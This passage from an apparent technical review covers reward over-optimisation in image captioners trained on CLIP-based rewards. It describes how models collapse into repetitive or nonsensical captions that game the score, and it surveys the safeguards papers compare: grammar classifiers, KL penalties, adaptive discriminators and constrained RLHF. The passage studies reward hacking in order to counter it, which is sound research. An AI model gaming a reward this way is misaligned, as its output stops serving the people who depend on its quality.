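The classifier accepted a larger share of the captions from a model trained on PAC-S, a score computed with a version of CLIP trained further on cleaner captions. When this model used the ResNet-50 encoder, its captions averaged 5.5 repeated words, almost the same as the 5.6 for the 2022 captioner without the grammar term, but the classifier still accepted 71.6% of them.

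The captions may have been repetitive but grammatical, for example with "in the background" added twice, or the classifier may have missed real errors. Moratelli and colleagues did not ask people to label the same captions, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the figures. Either way, a high grammar score does not guarantee that a caption avoids pointless repetition.

### The same models on other datasets

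The classifier was trained on COCO captions, so it might have helped only with COCO's photographs. Moratelli and colleagues tested both released captioners on five other datasets. In each pair of figures, the first is for CLIP-S alone and the second is for the combined reward.

| Dataset | Images | CIDEr | CLIP-S | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | everyday photographs | 11.2 → 71.0 | 0.843 → 0.779 | 0.837 → 0.839 |
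| Flickr30k | everyday photographs | 10.0 → 36.8 | 0.818 → 0.755 | 0.839 → 0.839 |
| nocaps | objects absent from COCO | 10.9 → 54.0 | 0.765 → 0.712 | 0.819 → 0.822 |
| VizWiz | pictures taken by blind people | 4.7 → 20.4 | 0.693 → 0.648 | 0.784 → 0.774 |
| TextCaps | images containing text | 7.6 → 26.8 | 0.731 → 0.680 | 0.813 → 0.814 |
| Conceptual Captions | web images | 3.6 → 18.0 | 0.717 → 0.671 | 0.784 → 0.790 |

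CIDEr rose and CLIP-S fell on every dataset. The captioner kept much of its improved language on unfamiliar images, including images of objects that COCO does not cover. This makes sense, since it had learned one style and used it for every picture.

The grammar term hardly changed similarity to the image as measured by PAC-S, but it lowered CLIP-S by 0.045 to 0.064. The two scores may differ because PAC-S comes from a model trained on cleaner captions, so it may partly reward normal wording, which could hide a loss of content. The first captioner was trained to raise CLIP-S, so its high CLIP-S score may be inflated. The true loss of content probably lies between the two estimates, but neither score can measure it well.

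### Longer captions and leftover over-optimisation

*Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto, 2022) gives a more independent measure of R@1 because it uses VSE++, an older retrieval model that does not rely on CLIP. It tests the released captioners trained with imitation, CIDEr and the combined reward, but not the one trained with CLIP-S alone.

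| Captioner | Words per caption | Different words used | CIDEr | SPICE | R@1 (VSE++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 9.4 | 1,174 | 113.8 | 20.9 | 26.2 |
| CIDEr | 9.5 | 691 | 126.0 | 22.8 | 27.1 |
| CLIP-S + grammar | 13.0 | 952 | 74.1 | 19.8 | 44.2 |
| CLIP-S + grammar, retrained briefly | 12.2 | 1,001 | 82.5 | 20.6 | 45.5 |

When VSE++ did the retrieval, the combined reward raised R@1 by 18 points over imitation, compared with 14 points when CLIP did. The captions were more specific, and the improvement did not depend on quirks of CLIP. VSE++ retrieval is a weak test of grammar, however, because a model can find the right image from the right words in an ungrammatical sentence.

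Much of the extra information came from length. The captions were 37% longer than those from CIDEr training, which Honda and colleagues consider a drawback because a good description should be concise. They also found that the captioner used fewer different words than the imitation-trained one, even though it wrote more. They argue that reinforcement learning can only reward words the captioner produces, and since those are mostly common words, training makes them even more common. The captioner still wrote 4,847 distinct captions for 5,000 images, compared with 3,650 after CIDEr training.

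These figures show that if the classifier had learned to penalise long captions, the effect was too weak to stop the captioner from writing longer captions than it did after imitation learning. A bias against rare words is harder to rule out, because the fall in vocabulary could come from the classifier or from reinforcement learning in general.

#### Retraining on human captions

Honda and colleagues then tried to improve the finished captioner by retraining only its last layer, which converts the network's internal state into a score for each word. They trained it for one more pass on the reference captions. In their best version, the loss gave less weight to words that already had a high probability under the original captioner. To generate captions, they combined the probabilities from the old and new layers. The retraining took 40 minutes on one graphics card.

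CIDEr rose from 74.1 to 82.5, and SPICE also improved. R@1 rose slightly, and CLIP-S stayed at 79.2 on a scale of 100. The researchers concluded that the retraining had restored quality that the captioner had lost through "over-optimization" for CLIP-S.

That conclusion is reasonable, but others are possible. Training on reference captions pulls a captioner towards their phrasing, and the captions also became shorter, so CIDEr could rise without any improvement that a reader would notice. However, the same method lowered the CIDEr score of the CIDEr-trained captioner from 126.0 to 112.3, so it doesn't raise the score automatically. It is more telling that CLIP-S and R@1 did not fall. If a brief correction could improve the wording without losing detail, at least some of the unusual wording wasn't needed to convey that detail.

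Honda and colleagues' result supports the idea that the grammar term left some over-optimisation behind. It doesn't show how much of this people would notice, because they ran a human evaluation for another captioner but not for this one.

### A human comparison through a common rival

The DiCO study comes closest to the missing human test. More than 50 people compared DiCO's captions for COCO images with those from seven other models, giving about 3,000 judgements on each of two criteria. For helpfulness, they chose the caption that would be more useful to someone who couldn't see the image. For correctness, they considered both grammar and whether the caption fitted the picture. A tie counted as half a vote for each side.

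Moratelli and colleagues compared DiCO with other captioners, including both from 2022. They also used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to judge the captions against the references. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each captioner won against DiCO.

| Captioner | Helpfulness | Correctness | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S alone | 11.2 | 17.9 | 21.5 |
| CLIP-S + grammar | 41.3 | 36.7 | 43.0 |

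If the judgements were spread evenly across the seven rivals, each comparison would rest on roughly 430 judgements per criterion. Chance would then move a percentage by only a few points, so a 30-point difference in helpfulness is convincing. Both captioners were also compared with the same rival, which had a stronger image encoder than either of them.

Nobody directly compared the captioners trained with and without the grammar term, but their results against DiCO allow a rough estimate using the Bradley–Terry model. This model assumes that each captioner has a fixed strength and that the odds of one beating another are the ratio of their strengths. For helpfulness, the odds of beating DiCO were 0.413/0.587 = 0.70 with the grammar term and 0.112/0.888 = 0.13 without it. The ratio of these odds is about 5.6, so people would prefer the captioner with the grammar term about 85% of the time.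 The same calculation for correctness gives 73%. Both estimates depend on the model's assumption.

The gain in correctness was smaller than the gain in helpfulness, even though only the correctness question mentioned grammar. That question also asked about the picture, and a grammar score does not directly help a model describe a picture accurately. BLIP-2, a much larger model trained on far more data, was almost level with DiCO on both criteria, at 49.1% and 48.6%. MiniGPT-v2, another large model, won less often than the 2022 captioner on helpfulness (33.3% against 41.3%) but more often on correctness (42.9% against 36.7%). This pattern is consistent with the 2022 captioner giving more detail than usual and getting some of it wrong.

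## Keeping the captioner close to a language model, 2022 to 2024

A grammar classifier penalises captions that resemble deliberately damaged ones. The main alternative penalises text that is improbable under a language model or under the captioner as it was before reward training, so it needs no damaged captions. Two captioning systems, ESPER and DiCO, illustrate this method and its drawbacks.

### ESPER

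*Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, May 2022) introduced ESPER, which uses a CLIP reward to turn GPT-2, a language model trained only on text, into a captioner. A small network converts CLIP's vector for an image into ten vectors, which GPT-2 receives as if they were the opening of a text. Reward training changes only this network's 8 million weights and leaves GPT-2 and CLIP as they were. Keeping GPT-2 fixed already limits how far the language can drift.

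The semantic reward is 50 × cosine − 10. It is zero at a cosine of 0.20 and rises by 1 for every further 0.02. Yu and colleagues expected that incoherent text might also score well, so they added three fluency terms:

- a KL penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) that becomes more probable than it was under the original language model
- a penalty for any token whose negative log probability, under a model that receives only the text, exceeds 70 divided by the number of tokens in the text
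- a penalty for repeated words, pairs of words and triples of words

The second term penalizes a token only if its probability falls below a threshold. In a ten-token caption the limit is 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,100. In a 20-token caption it is 3.5, or about 1 in 33. A correct but unusual noun with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is therefore penalized only in the longer caption. The penalty appears to be 0.1 times the amount over the limit, here 0.34, and a rise of 0.007 in the cosine would offset it.

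#### Why probable text can be repetitive

The third term is there because language models often give repeated phrases a high probability, and each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. Suppose the words of "in the background" have an average log probability of −2.5 the first time, −1.0 the second and −0.3 the third. The average over all nine words is about −1.3, so the repetitive version looks more fluent than a single use of the phrase.

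ESPER's other two fluency terms do little to prevent repetition. The repeated words are well under the likelihood threshold, and the KL penalty is small wherever the original model also gave a repeat high probability, so a separate rule has to count repetitions directly.

Yu and colleagues' repetition penalty looks mild. They multiply a weighted count of repetitions by 0.025. If all the weights were 1, repeating a three-word phrase would add three words, two pairs and one triple to the count, for a penalty of 0.15. A rise of only 0.003 in the cosine would offset that. Repetition appears in one of their published captions, "A toilet is flushed and flushed again," which comes from a version of ESPER that describes sounds.

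Yu and colleagues write that the likelihood term helped, but their main experiments do not remove the three terms one at a time. So it is unclear whether the penalties kept the text fluent or whether freezing GPT-2 alone would have been enough.

#### What the language model contributed

The choice of language model made a large difference. With ordinary GPT-2, ESPER scored 29.1 CIDEr on COCO. When Yu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on COCO's captions beforehand, without the images, the score rose to 78.2. The best earlier system trained without matched images and captions scored 63.6. Lee and colleagues had seen the same effect in their translation game, where a language model trained on captions preserved the English better than one trained on Wikipedia.

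A language model also adds content that the image does not support. When prompted for a news item about a photograph of a cat, ESPER generated text saying that the cat's name was Tiger and that its owner had got it back. For a photograph of a man with an umbrella under a clear sky, it described the weather as rainy in some writing styles and clear in another. A likelihood term does not discourage such text, because the text is probable.

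*Fusing Pre-trained Language Models with Multimodal Prompts through Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of the work, reports how people rated the output for 100 images in six styles of writing. They rated ESPER's text as more relevant and informative than that of ZeroCap, which uses CLIP to steer GPT-2 while it writes. ZeroCap's text was slightly more fluent, perhaps because it was shorter and had less room for mistakes. Small differences in fluency mean little here because the raters' agreement on it was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 for relevance.

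### Deriving DiCO's loss

DiCO, short for Direct CLIP-based Optimization, keeps the model being trained close to an earlier captioner instead of a general language model. Moratelli and colleagues turn the KL-penalised objective into a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise, with no reinforcement learning. The derivation follows direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on human preferences.

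The first step uses the known solution of the penalised objective, in which the best captioner π* multiplies the earlier captioner's probability π₀ by exp(r/β) and divides by a constant Z. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(I, c) = β · log [ π*(c | I) / π₀(c | I) ] + β · log Z(I)

A caption's reward is therefore β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the caption is under the best captioner than under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the image. That term is impractical to calculate because it contains Z, a sum over all possible captions.

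The second step brings in the image-text score. For each image, the captioner writes five captions by beam search, and CLIP-S or PAC-S scores them. The caption with the highest score is the winner, c_w, and the other four are the losers, c₁ to c₄. Moratelli and colleagues want a reward that puts the winner above a weighted average of the losers, so they minimise

− log σ( r(I, c_w) − Σᵢ γᵢ · r(I, cᵢ) )

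where σ is the sigmoid and the weights γᵢ add up to 1. A loser's weight grows with its distance from the winner:

γᵢ ∝ exp( 300 × [score(c_w) − score(cᵢ)] )

The factor of 300 makes the weights very uneven. If the winner scores 0.86 and the losers score 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82, the one scoring 0.82 gets 95% of the weight. In that case the loss mostly compares the best caption in the beam with the worst.

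The third step substitutes the first formula into the second. All five captions describe the same image, so they share the term β · log Z(I). The winner contributes it once, and the losers subtract it with weights that add up to 1, so it cancels. With π for the captioner in training, what remains is

L = − log σ( β · log [ π(c_w | I) / π₀(c_w | I) ] − β · Σᵢ γᵢ · log [ π(cᵢ | I) / π₀(cᵢ | I) ] )

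Every quantity in this loss is a probability that one of the two captioners can calculate. At the start of training the captioners are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves every loser's, the value inside the sigmoid with β = 0.2 becomes 0.2 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.28, and the loss falls to 0.56.

#### What β controls

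The push to separate the winner from the losers weakens as the gap between them grows. With β = 0.2, it falls to half its initial strength when the winner's odds against the losers are 243 times what they were under the earlier captioner. With β = 0.3, this happens at 39 times the earlier odds, and with β = 0.05 at about 3.5 billion times. A large β therefore weakens the push while the captioner is still close to where it began.

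This protection has gaps. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so the winner's probability can fall as long as the losers' probabilities fall faster. The loss also applies only to captions in the beam. An image-text score alone determines the winner, so a broken caption with the highest score would become more probable. DiCO relies on the beam containing mostly well-formed sentences, which it does at the start because the captioner has learned from human captions.

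### DiCO against self-critical training

Moratelli and colleagues trained the same captioner on the same rewards with DiCO and with self-critical training. The last column is the share of captions that the 2022 grammar classifier labelled correct.

| Encoder and reward | Training | CIDEr | R@1 | Repeated words | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50, CLIP-S | Self-critical | 3.1 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 24.7% |
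| RN50, CLIP-S | DiCO | 78.9 | 37.5 | 1.6 | 96.1% |
| RN50, PAC-S | Self-critical | 32.2 | 44.3 | 5.5 | 71.6% |
| RN50, PAC-S | DiCO | 79.8 | 44.3 | 2.1 | 94.4% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP-S | Self-critical | 1.1 | 43.4 | 11.2 | 3.9% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP-S | DiCO | 81.7 | 46.3 | 1.9 | 94.8% |
| ViT-B/32, PAC-S | Self-critical | 40.7 | 50.0 | 5.1 | 73.3% |
| ViT-B/32, PAC-S | DiCO | 84.8 | 52.9 | 1.9 | 96.4% |

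DiCO brought repetition close to that of an imitation-trained captioner, about 1.5 repeated words per caption, and its R@1 was never lower than with self-critical training. For one photograph, the self-critical captioner wrote "rusty" six times in a row before "scissors", while DiCO's caption begins "A rusted scissors sticking out of a metal fence".

With the ViT-B/32 encoder and CLIP-S as the reward, self-critical training reached a higher CLIP-S than DiCO (0.851 against 0.825) but a lower R@1. This fits the idea that some words in collapsed captions raise the caption's similarity to every image without helping to identify the right one.

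#### Quality during training

Moratelli and colleagues also tracked the scores during training. Under self-critical training with PAC-S as the reward, the version of PAC-S that also uses reference captions peaked after the first pass through the data and then fell. Under DiCO, that score rose above its level after imitation training, and CIDEr declined much less than under self-critical training.

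Sample captions show the same decline. After 10,000 steps of self-critical training, the caption for a photograph of a pizza mentioned the pizza and the picnic table twice each. After 100,000 steps, it ended in "surface poles hand", and captions for a motorcycle and a game of frisbee ended in "surface poles top" and "surface poles leg". This was the same kind of collapse as the earlier one into "motion stance", but with a different score.

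These curves are the best evidence so far that a safeguard can delay over-optimisation in a captioner. However, the reference-based score includes PAC-S, so the evidence is not independent. Moratelli and colleagues also used that score to choose which version of each captioner to report, so the self-critical results for PAC-S show the method near its best.

#### Comparing captioners at equal reward

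DiCO might simply be slower, and so have moved less far along the same curve when training stopped. Results for different numbers of losers help rule this out. All the captioners in this table use the ViT-L/14 encoder, and all but the first were trained on PAC-S.

| Training | PAC-S | CIDEr | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.831 | 126.6 | 27.7 |
| DiCO, 1 loser | 0.861 | 109.5 | 41.4 |
| DiCO, 2 losers | 0.871 | 99.9 | 46.2 |
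| DiCO, 4 losers | 0.877 | 89.1 | 50.9 |
| DiCO, 7 losers | 0.876 | 86.5 | 50.5 |
| Self-critical | 0.862 | 51.1 | 46.7 |

With one losing caption, DiCO reached almost the same PAC-S as self-critical training and more than twice the CIDEr. With two, it nearly matched self-critical training on R@1 and still had almost twice the CIDEr. DiCO therefore achieves a better trade-off between caption-image matching and CIDEr, which stopping self-critical training earlier would not explain.

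CIDEr is a lenient measure in this comparison, however, because any method that stays close to the imitation-trained captioner will tend to keep a high CIDEr. The table also shows that each gain in R@1, up to four losers, came with a loss in CIDEr. Changing β produced a similar trade-off. Moratelli and colleagues tried six values and chose 0.2 as a compromise, because the larger values kept CIDEr above 100 but gave lower CLIP-S and PAC-S.

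#### The same objective with reinforcement learning

The KL penalty alone does not explain DiCO's results. Moratelli and colleagues also trained a captioner on CLIP-S with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that ESPER uses. PPO is the usual way to maximise the objective from which they derived DiCO. CIDEr fell to 2.3 and R@1 to 19.5%. The reward itself, CLIP-S, also fell, from 0.758 to 0.732. Over-optimisation would have raised the reward, so this looks like a failure of training. They do not report how they set the penalty in that run, and a better-tuned penalty might have worked.

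Moratelli and colleagues also tried human ratings as the reward, training a reward model on about 50,000 rated captions of 3,500 images. The resulting captioner had a CIDEr of 57.9 and an R@1 of 24.7%, both worse than after imitation training. They attribute this to the small amount of data.

### The 2022 classifier as a judge of DiCO

The grammar classifier's score is a fairer measure of DiCO than of the captioner trained to maximize it, because DiCO's reward did not include it. The score also clearly separates DiCO's captions from the collapsed ones. But Moratelli and colleagues don't report what share of human captions the classifier would accept, so 94% to 96% is hard to interpret.

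The classifier learned from text corrupted in five ways, and some real errors resemble none of them. "A rusted scissors" has the wrong article, and so does another published DiCO caption, which begins "A asian woman". The corruption program could produce such a phrase only if a swap or removal happened to create it. The classifier may therefore not have learned to penalise these mistakes much, although nobody has published its scores for these two captions.

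It may also overrate DiCO, whose captions stay close to the COCO style that the classifier was trained to accept. A grammatical caption in a different style might score lower, so the comparison could favour methods that change the wording least.

The classifier also misses factual mistakes. Moratelli and colleagues report that DiCO described balloons as kites and a seal as a stuffed animal, and that it sometimes defaulted to what captions usually mention when the main subject was unclear. Staying close to the earlier captioner can preserve its mistakes as well as its grammar.

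### A fluent start and small steps

An explicit penalty may be unnecessary if training changes the captioner only slightly. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained captioners on a CLIP reward with no fluency term. They report noticing no repetition or ungrammatical text, which they attribute to starting from fluent models.

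Two other features of their method, DiscriTune, probably helped. One is a very low learning rate, 10⁻⁷. Their optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so 24,000 steps on COCO could move a weight by about 0.0024 at most. The other is the reward, which compares the right image i with 99 others:

R = log [ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ]

where sⱼ is CLIP's matching score between the caption and image j. If a stray word adds the same amount to all 100 scores, that amount cancels and the reward does not change. Words like "motion stance" would therefore earn nothing unless they suited one image better than the rest. Dessì and colleagues also tried plain similarity as the reward and found slightly worse retrieval, 85.2% against 86.2%, but they do not report whether it made the captions less fluent.

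On COCO, DiscriTune increased the rate at which CLIP picked the correct image out of 100 from 74.2% to 84.8%, while CIDEr fell only from 108.6 to 105.4. CIDEr fell much more, from 87.2 to 55.3, for a captioner trained on Conceptual Captions, whose texts come from web pages and often say little about the picture. A drop that large would normally suggest serious damage.

However, the new captions helped people more. People picked the right image out of ten similar ones 47.6% of the time with DiscriTune's captions, 42.8% with human-written captions and 36.2% with the original captioner's. For one picture, the original captioner had copied the web text "digital art selected for the #", and DiscriTune wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". A strong KL penalty would have discouraged this kind of change. But the test only measured whether people could identify the image, so a caption could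 succeed despite imperfect grammar or a false detail, as did one that described an avatar as a bird.

*VLRM* (Dzabraev, Kunitsyn and Ivanyuta, 2024) applied reinforcement learning to BLIP-2, which already writes fluent text. The rewards came from CLIP and from BLIP-2's own image-text matching model. The captions became longer and more comprehensive, and R@1 on COCO reached 90%. The retrieval also used CLIP, so this figure is not independent of the reward, and it does not measure fluency.

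### Fixed weights and thresholds

Any reward with several parts needs a way to balance them. Cho and colleagues used a fixed weight, so a gain of 0.10 in CLIP-S always offsets a loss of 0.20 in the grammar score, whether the caption was initially excellent or barely readable.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this problem for language models whose reward combines several simpler rewards. Each component is a useful guide only up to a certain value, and raising it further makes the text worse. They found that these values shift when components are correlated, so a limit measured for one component alone may be wrong once another is added. PAC-S and a grammar score would probably be correlated, since PAC-S already favours normal wording to some extent.

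Their remedy is to set a threshold for each component and adjust the weights during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one way to do this with a single reward model. Researchers first train without a KL penalty and use a more trustworthy "gold" score to find the reward level at which quality peaks. They then train again, keeping the model as close as possible to the original while raising the reward to that level and no further.

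For CLIP-S, such a threshold would act as a ceiling. A grammar score needs a floor instead, as in the methods that *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes, which maximise one main objective while keeping the others above a minimum. Applied to captions, with b for the minimum average grammar score, training would maximise

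average CLIP-S + λ · (average g − b)

and adjust the weight λ as it went along:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (b − average g) )

η sets how quickly the weight λ changes. With b = 0.90 and η = 1, an average grammar score of 0.60 raises λ by 0.30 at each update, so the grammar term counts for more until the captions improve. If the average reaches 0.95, λ falls by 0.05 per update and CLIP-S counts for more again.

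This removes the need to guess a weight, but researchers still have to choose b. A floor on the average also allows some very bad captions, since 90% with a score of 1 and 10% with a score of 0 would satisfy it. Setting a ceiling on CLIP-S requires collecting human ratings at many points during training to find where quality peaks.

Two of the captioning methods already behave partly like thresholds. ESPER's likelihood term does not penalize a token unless its probability falls below the limit. The grammar score has a similar effect because it levels off near 1. But neither method adjusts its weights during training.

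### The case for each safeguard

A KL penalty discourages any ending that the earlier captioner would not have produced, such as "motion stance" or "surface poles", so it also covers kinds of error that nobody has predicted. A grammar classifier, by contrast, has to generalise from the kinds of error in its training data, and it accepted most of the repetitive captions from self-critical training on PAC-S.

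On the other hand, a KL penalty lowers the reward for every change in wording, good or bad. This matters little when the earlier captioner already writes the kind of caption people want, but more when the aim is to change the style, as with Conceptual Captions, or to add details that the training captions left out. In principle, a grammar score would let the captioner freely change its vocabulary, length and level of detail, as long as the sentences remained well formed. In practice, the 2022 classifier also learned something of COCO's style, so it still restricted these changes somewhat.

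The closest comparison between the two uses captioners with the same type of image encoder and CLIP-S in both rewards.

| Safeguard | CIDEr, COCO | R@1, COCO | CIDEr, Flickr30k | CIDEr, FineCapEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar score | 71.0 | 35.3 | 36.8 | 19.1 |
| DiCO | 78.9 | 37.5 | 44.9 | 17.2 |

DiCO did better on COCO and Flickr30k, whose references are short, while the captioner with the grammar score did better on FineCapEval, whose references are long and detailed. This would be expected if DiCO held the captioner closer to COCO's style, but the gap on FineCapEval is small. The captioners also differ in size and training method, and only Moratelli and colleagues are known to have used reference captions to decide when to stop training. Their human study, in which people preferred DiCO, is also inconclusive because that version of DiCO had a stronger image encoder and used PAC-S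 as its reward.

None of these papers includes a fair test, which would train one captioner with a KL penalty, one with a grammar score and one with both. The two could work well together, with a weak penalty to catch unforeseen errors and a grammar classifier to catch familiar ones. DiCO's losing captions would be an unreliable source of real errors for training such a classifier, because an image-text score picks them and they are often good sentences that mention less of the picture.

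## Negatives taken from the captioner's own output, 2023 to 2024

Cho and colleagues' program damages captions at random. A captioner in training tries thousands of captions and learns to repeat whatever the reward overvalues, which may look nothing like a random deletion or shuffle. The 2022 classifier, for example, accepted most of the repetitive captions from one captioner trained on PAC-S. Researchers had trained classifiers on a captioner's own output since at least 2017, and from 2023 some combined this with a CLIP reward. A captioner that has already collapsed is a better source of real errors than DiCO's losing captions.

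Guan and Huang avoided machine-written negatives for their story score because a classifier can learn the quirks of the model that wrote them. This matters less for a reward, which only has to score the captioner being trained and should penalise that captioner's quirks.

### CgT-GAN

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell a model's output from human text while the model is still training. The two together form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CgT-GAN*, who are a different group from the one behind ESPER, used this method to train a captioner without matched images and captions. As in ESPER, the captioner is GPT-2, and the image reaches it as ten vectors. The discriminator is based on RoBERTa, another language model, and gives each sentence a score f(c). Training alternates between the two. The discriminator learns to score sentences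 from a human corpus above the captioner's latest captions, and self-critical training improves the captioner on the reward

R(I, c) = f(c) + r(I, c)

The semantic reward r is higher for captions that are close to a weighted average of CLIP's vectors for the sentences in the corpus. The sentences closest to the image get the most weight, so the reward compares the caption with the image only indirectly.

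Yu and colleagues tested each part of the reward on COCO images, using either COCO's captions or web text from Conceptual Captions as the corpus.

| Reward | CIDEr, COCO corpus | SPICE, COCO corpus | CIDEr, web corpus | SPICE, web corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator only | 75.6 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| CLIP reward only | 46.4 | 16.5 | 28.2 | 12.8 |
| Both | 108.1 | 20.5 | 49.8 | 12.5 |

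The combined result with COCO's captions is close to ClipCap's 113.1, from a similar captioner trained on matched pairs. With the web corpus, adding the discriminator raised CIDEr by 22 points but slightly lowered SPICE, so it improved the phrasing and not the content. Using the discriminator alone gave a CIDEr of 75.6 even though the discriminator does not receive the image, probably because GPT-2 had first learned to reconstruct sentences from their CLIP vectors.

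With a CLIP encoder and a GPT-2 of the same size as ESPER's, CgT-GAN scored 96.9 on CIDEr against ESPER's 78.2. The discriminator may not account for the whole difference, since CIDEr fell from 108.1 to 88.9 when Yu and colleagues replaced CgT-GAN's semantic reward with the plain cosine similarity between image and caption.

They introduced the rewards gradually to keep training stable. For the first 150 steps the captioner received only the discriminator's score, and over the next 2,350 steps they raised the weight of the CLIP reward until the two rewards were weighted equally. They report no run without this schedule, so it is unclear how much it helped.

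Some captions were still fluent but wrong. After training on the web corpus, CgT-GAN described a man and a girl on a motorcycle as a father and his daughter, a relationship the picture does not show.

### What an updated discriminator penalises

The best score for a caption is again p/(p + q), where p is its frequency among the human captions and q its frequency among the negatives. With an updated discriminator, q describes the captioner's current output. CgT-GAN's reward uses the score before the sigmoid, and the best value for that is

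f*(c) = log [ p(c) / q(c) ]

Averaged over the captioner's output, this is minus the KL divergence between its captions and the human ones. An ideal discriminator would therefore act as a KL penalty that keeps the captioner close to human captions instead of to an earlier model. The penalty would apply to the captions as a collection, because the discriminator receives no image. The captioner could change its description of any one picture as long as its captions overall still resembled human ones.

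Suppose "in the background" appears in 4% of human captions and 40% of generated ones. If the discriminator used only the presence of this phrase, captions containing it would get log 0.1, or −2.3. The phrase is grammatical, so the 2022 classifier could score the same captions near 1. If the captioner reduced its use of the phrase to 4%, an updated discriminator would stop penalising it, but one trained only on the earlier captions would keep penalising it and push its use below the human rate.

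The discriminator can also penalise correct details. If people rarely mention wet ground and the captioner often does, "wet" becomes a sign of machine-written text.

### Replacing the 2022 classifier with a discriminator

Chaffin, Kijak and Claveau (2024), in *Distinctive Image Captioning*, argued that a captioner can learn to trick a fixed classifier, so they used a discriminator that can adapt. The discriminator is a small network that takes CLIP's text vector as input, and CLIP stays unchanged. They first trained the discriminator to tell reference captions from those of an imitation-trained captioner, then updated it at every step of reward training. It easily reached very high accuracy, which is further evidence that CLIP's text vectors contain information about wording that CLIP-S barely reflects.

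They compared it with the released 2022 classifier in the same self-critical set-up, using the smallest version of the OFA captioning model. Self-BLEU measures how much the captions for different images overlap in wording, so lower scores mean more variety.

| Fluency term | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE | R@1 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 grammar classifier | 41.2 | 25.3 | 19.7 | 31.8 | 80.7 |
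| Updated discriminator | 46.2 | 24.3 | 18.5 | 34.7 | 68.9 |

The discriminator made the captions more specific and restored their variety to about its level after imitation, when Self-BLEU was 70.5. Chaffin and colleagues explain that CLIP rewards stock phrases such as "in the background", which the grammar classifier accepts but the discriminator learns to recognise. They also say that writing quality did not suffer, but the evidence is mixed, since CIDEr rose by 5 points while METEOR and SPICE each fell by about 1.

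This is the closest anyone came to comparing the captioner's own errors with artificial ones as negatives for a separate classifier, but the replacement also changed whether the classifier kept learning and whether its training had altered CLIP's text encoder. A run with the discriminator frozen after its initial training would have shown how much the later updates contributed.

#### Preventing the captioner from unlearning grammar

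Chaffin and colleagues' full method uses a stricter reward:

r = 0.94 · s + 0.06 · D(c)

D(c) is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the caption. The score s is roughly the sum of two margins in CLIP similarity. One is how much more similar the image is to its caption than to the best rival caption, and the other is how much more similar the caption is to its image than to the best rival image. A fluent but vague caption often has a negative s. Chaffin and colleagues warn that making such captions less probable can destroy the captioner's grammar, because the update moves the captioner away from a good sentence without moving it towards a better one.

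The discriminator can prevent this. Suppose two captions each have s = −0.05, which contributes −0.047 to the reward. The first is fluent and has D = 0.95, so the discriminator adds 0.057 and the total is +0.010. Training then makes that caption slightly more probable. The second is broken and has D = 0.05, so its total is −0.044 and training makes it less probable.

As a further safeguard, the captioner trains on the reference captions as if it had generated them, with more weight on those that earn a higher reward.

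| Training | CIDEr | R@1 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 109.0 | 17.1 | 70.5 |
| Weighted references only | 110.2 | 20.5 | 61.5 |
| Generated captions only | 76.1 | 35.2 | 58.0 |
| Both | 86.2 | 33.8 | 57.6 |

Adding the references to reward training raised CIDEr by 10 points and lowered R@1 by only 1.4 points. Chaffin and colleagues also expected the references to help a captioner recover from a collapse, but final scores can't show whether that happened.

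Both GAN-based systems update the discriminator that scores fluency and keep CLIP frozen. This avoids the private codes of the translation game, where both models were rewarded when they communicated successfully. The discriminator is instead trained to detect the captioner's output, which gives it no reward for sharing a code with the captioner.

### Self-Cap

Self-Cap, the method in Moratelli and colleagues' work on a self-trained reward model, collects its negatives once and uses them to repair CLIP itself.

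First, Moratelli and colleagues train two captioners until their language breaks down, one on a CLIP-S reward and one on PAC-S. (Their description of the method specifies the versions of these scores that also use reference captions.) Each captioner then describes the training images, and these captions become the negatives. One describes two seated men holding tennis rackets and ends with "on a tennis court court court".

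Next, they train CLIP further on COCO, with these captions as extra wrong answers. For image i, the loss is

Lᵢ = − log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / ( Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) + Σₖ exp(nᵢₖ) ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the scaled similarity between image i and reference caption j, and nᵢₖ its scaled similarity to broken caption k. A batch has 256 images, so the right reference competes with 255 other references and 512 broken captions. The usual loss for matching captions to images leaves out the broken ones. To save memory, the researchers train only small additions to CLIP's two encoders.

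Suppose a reference caption has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its image and the broken caption has 0.32. With CLIP's usual scaling factor of 100 and no other captions, the loss is log(1 + e²), or 2.13. Lowering the broken caption's similarity to 0.27 reduces the loss to 0.05.

Finally, they train a new captioner with the repaired CLIP as its only reward. There is no separate grammar score, so the one similarity score has to reflect both content and language.

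#### Results with three image encoders

The table compares the repaired CLIP and PAC-S as rewards for self-critical training. The R@1 figures for PAC-S come from the same group's DiCO study, in which Moratelli and colleagues used the same image encoders.

| Captioner's encoder | Reward | CIDEr | SPICE | Repeated words | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
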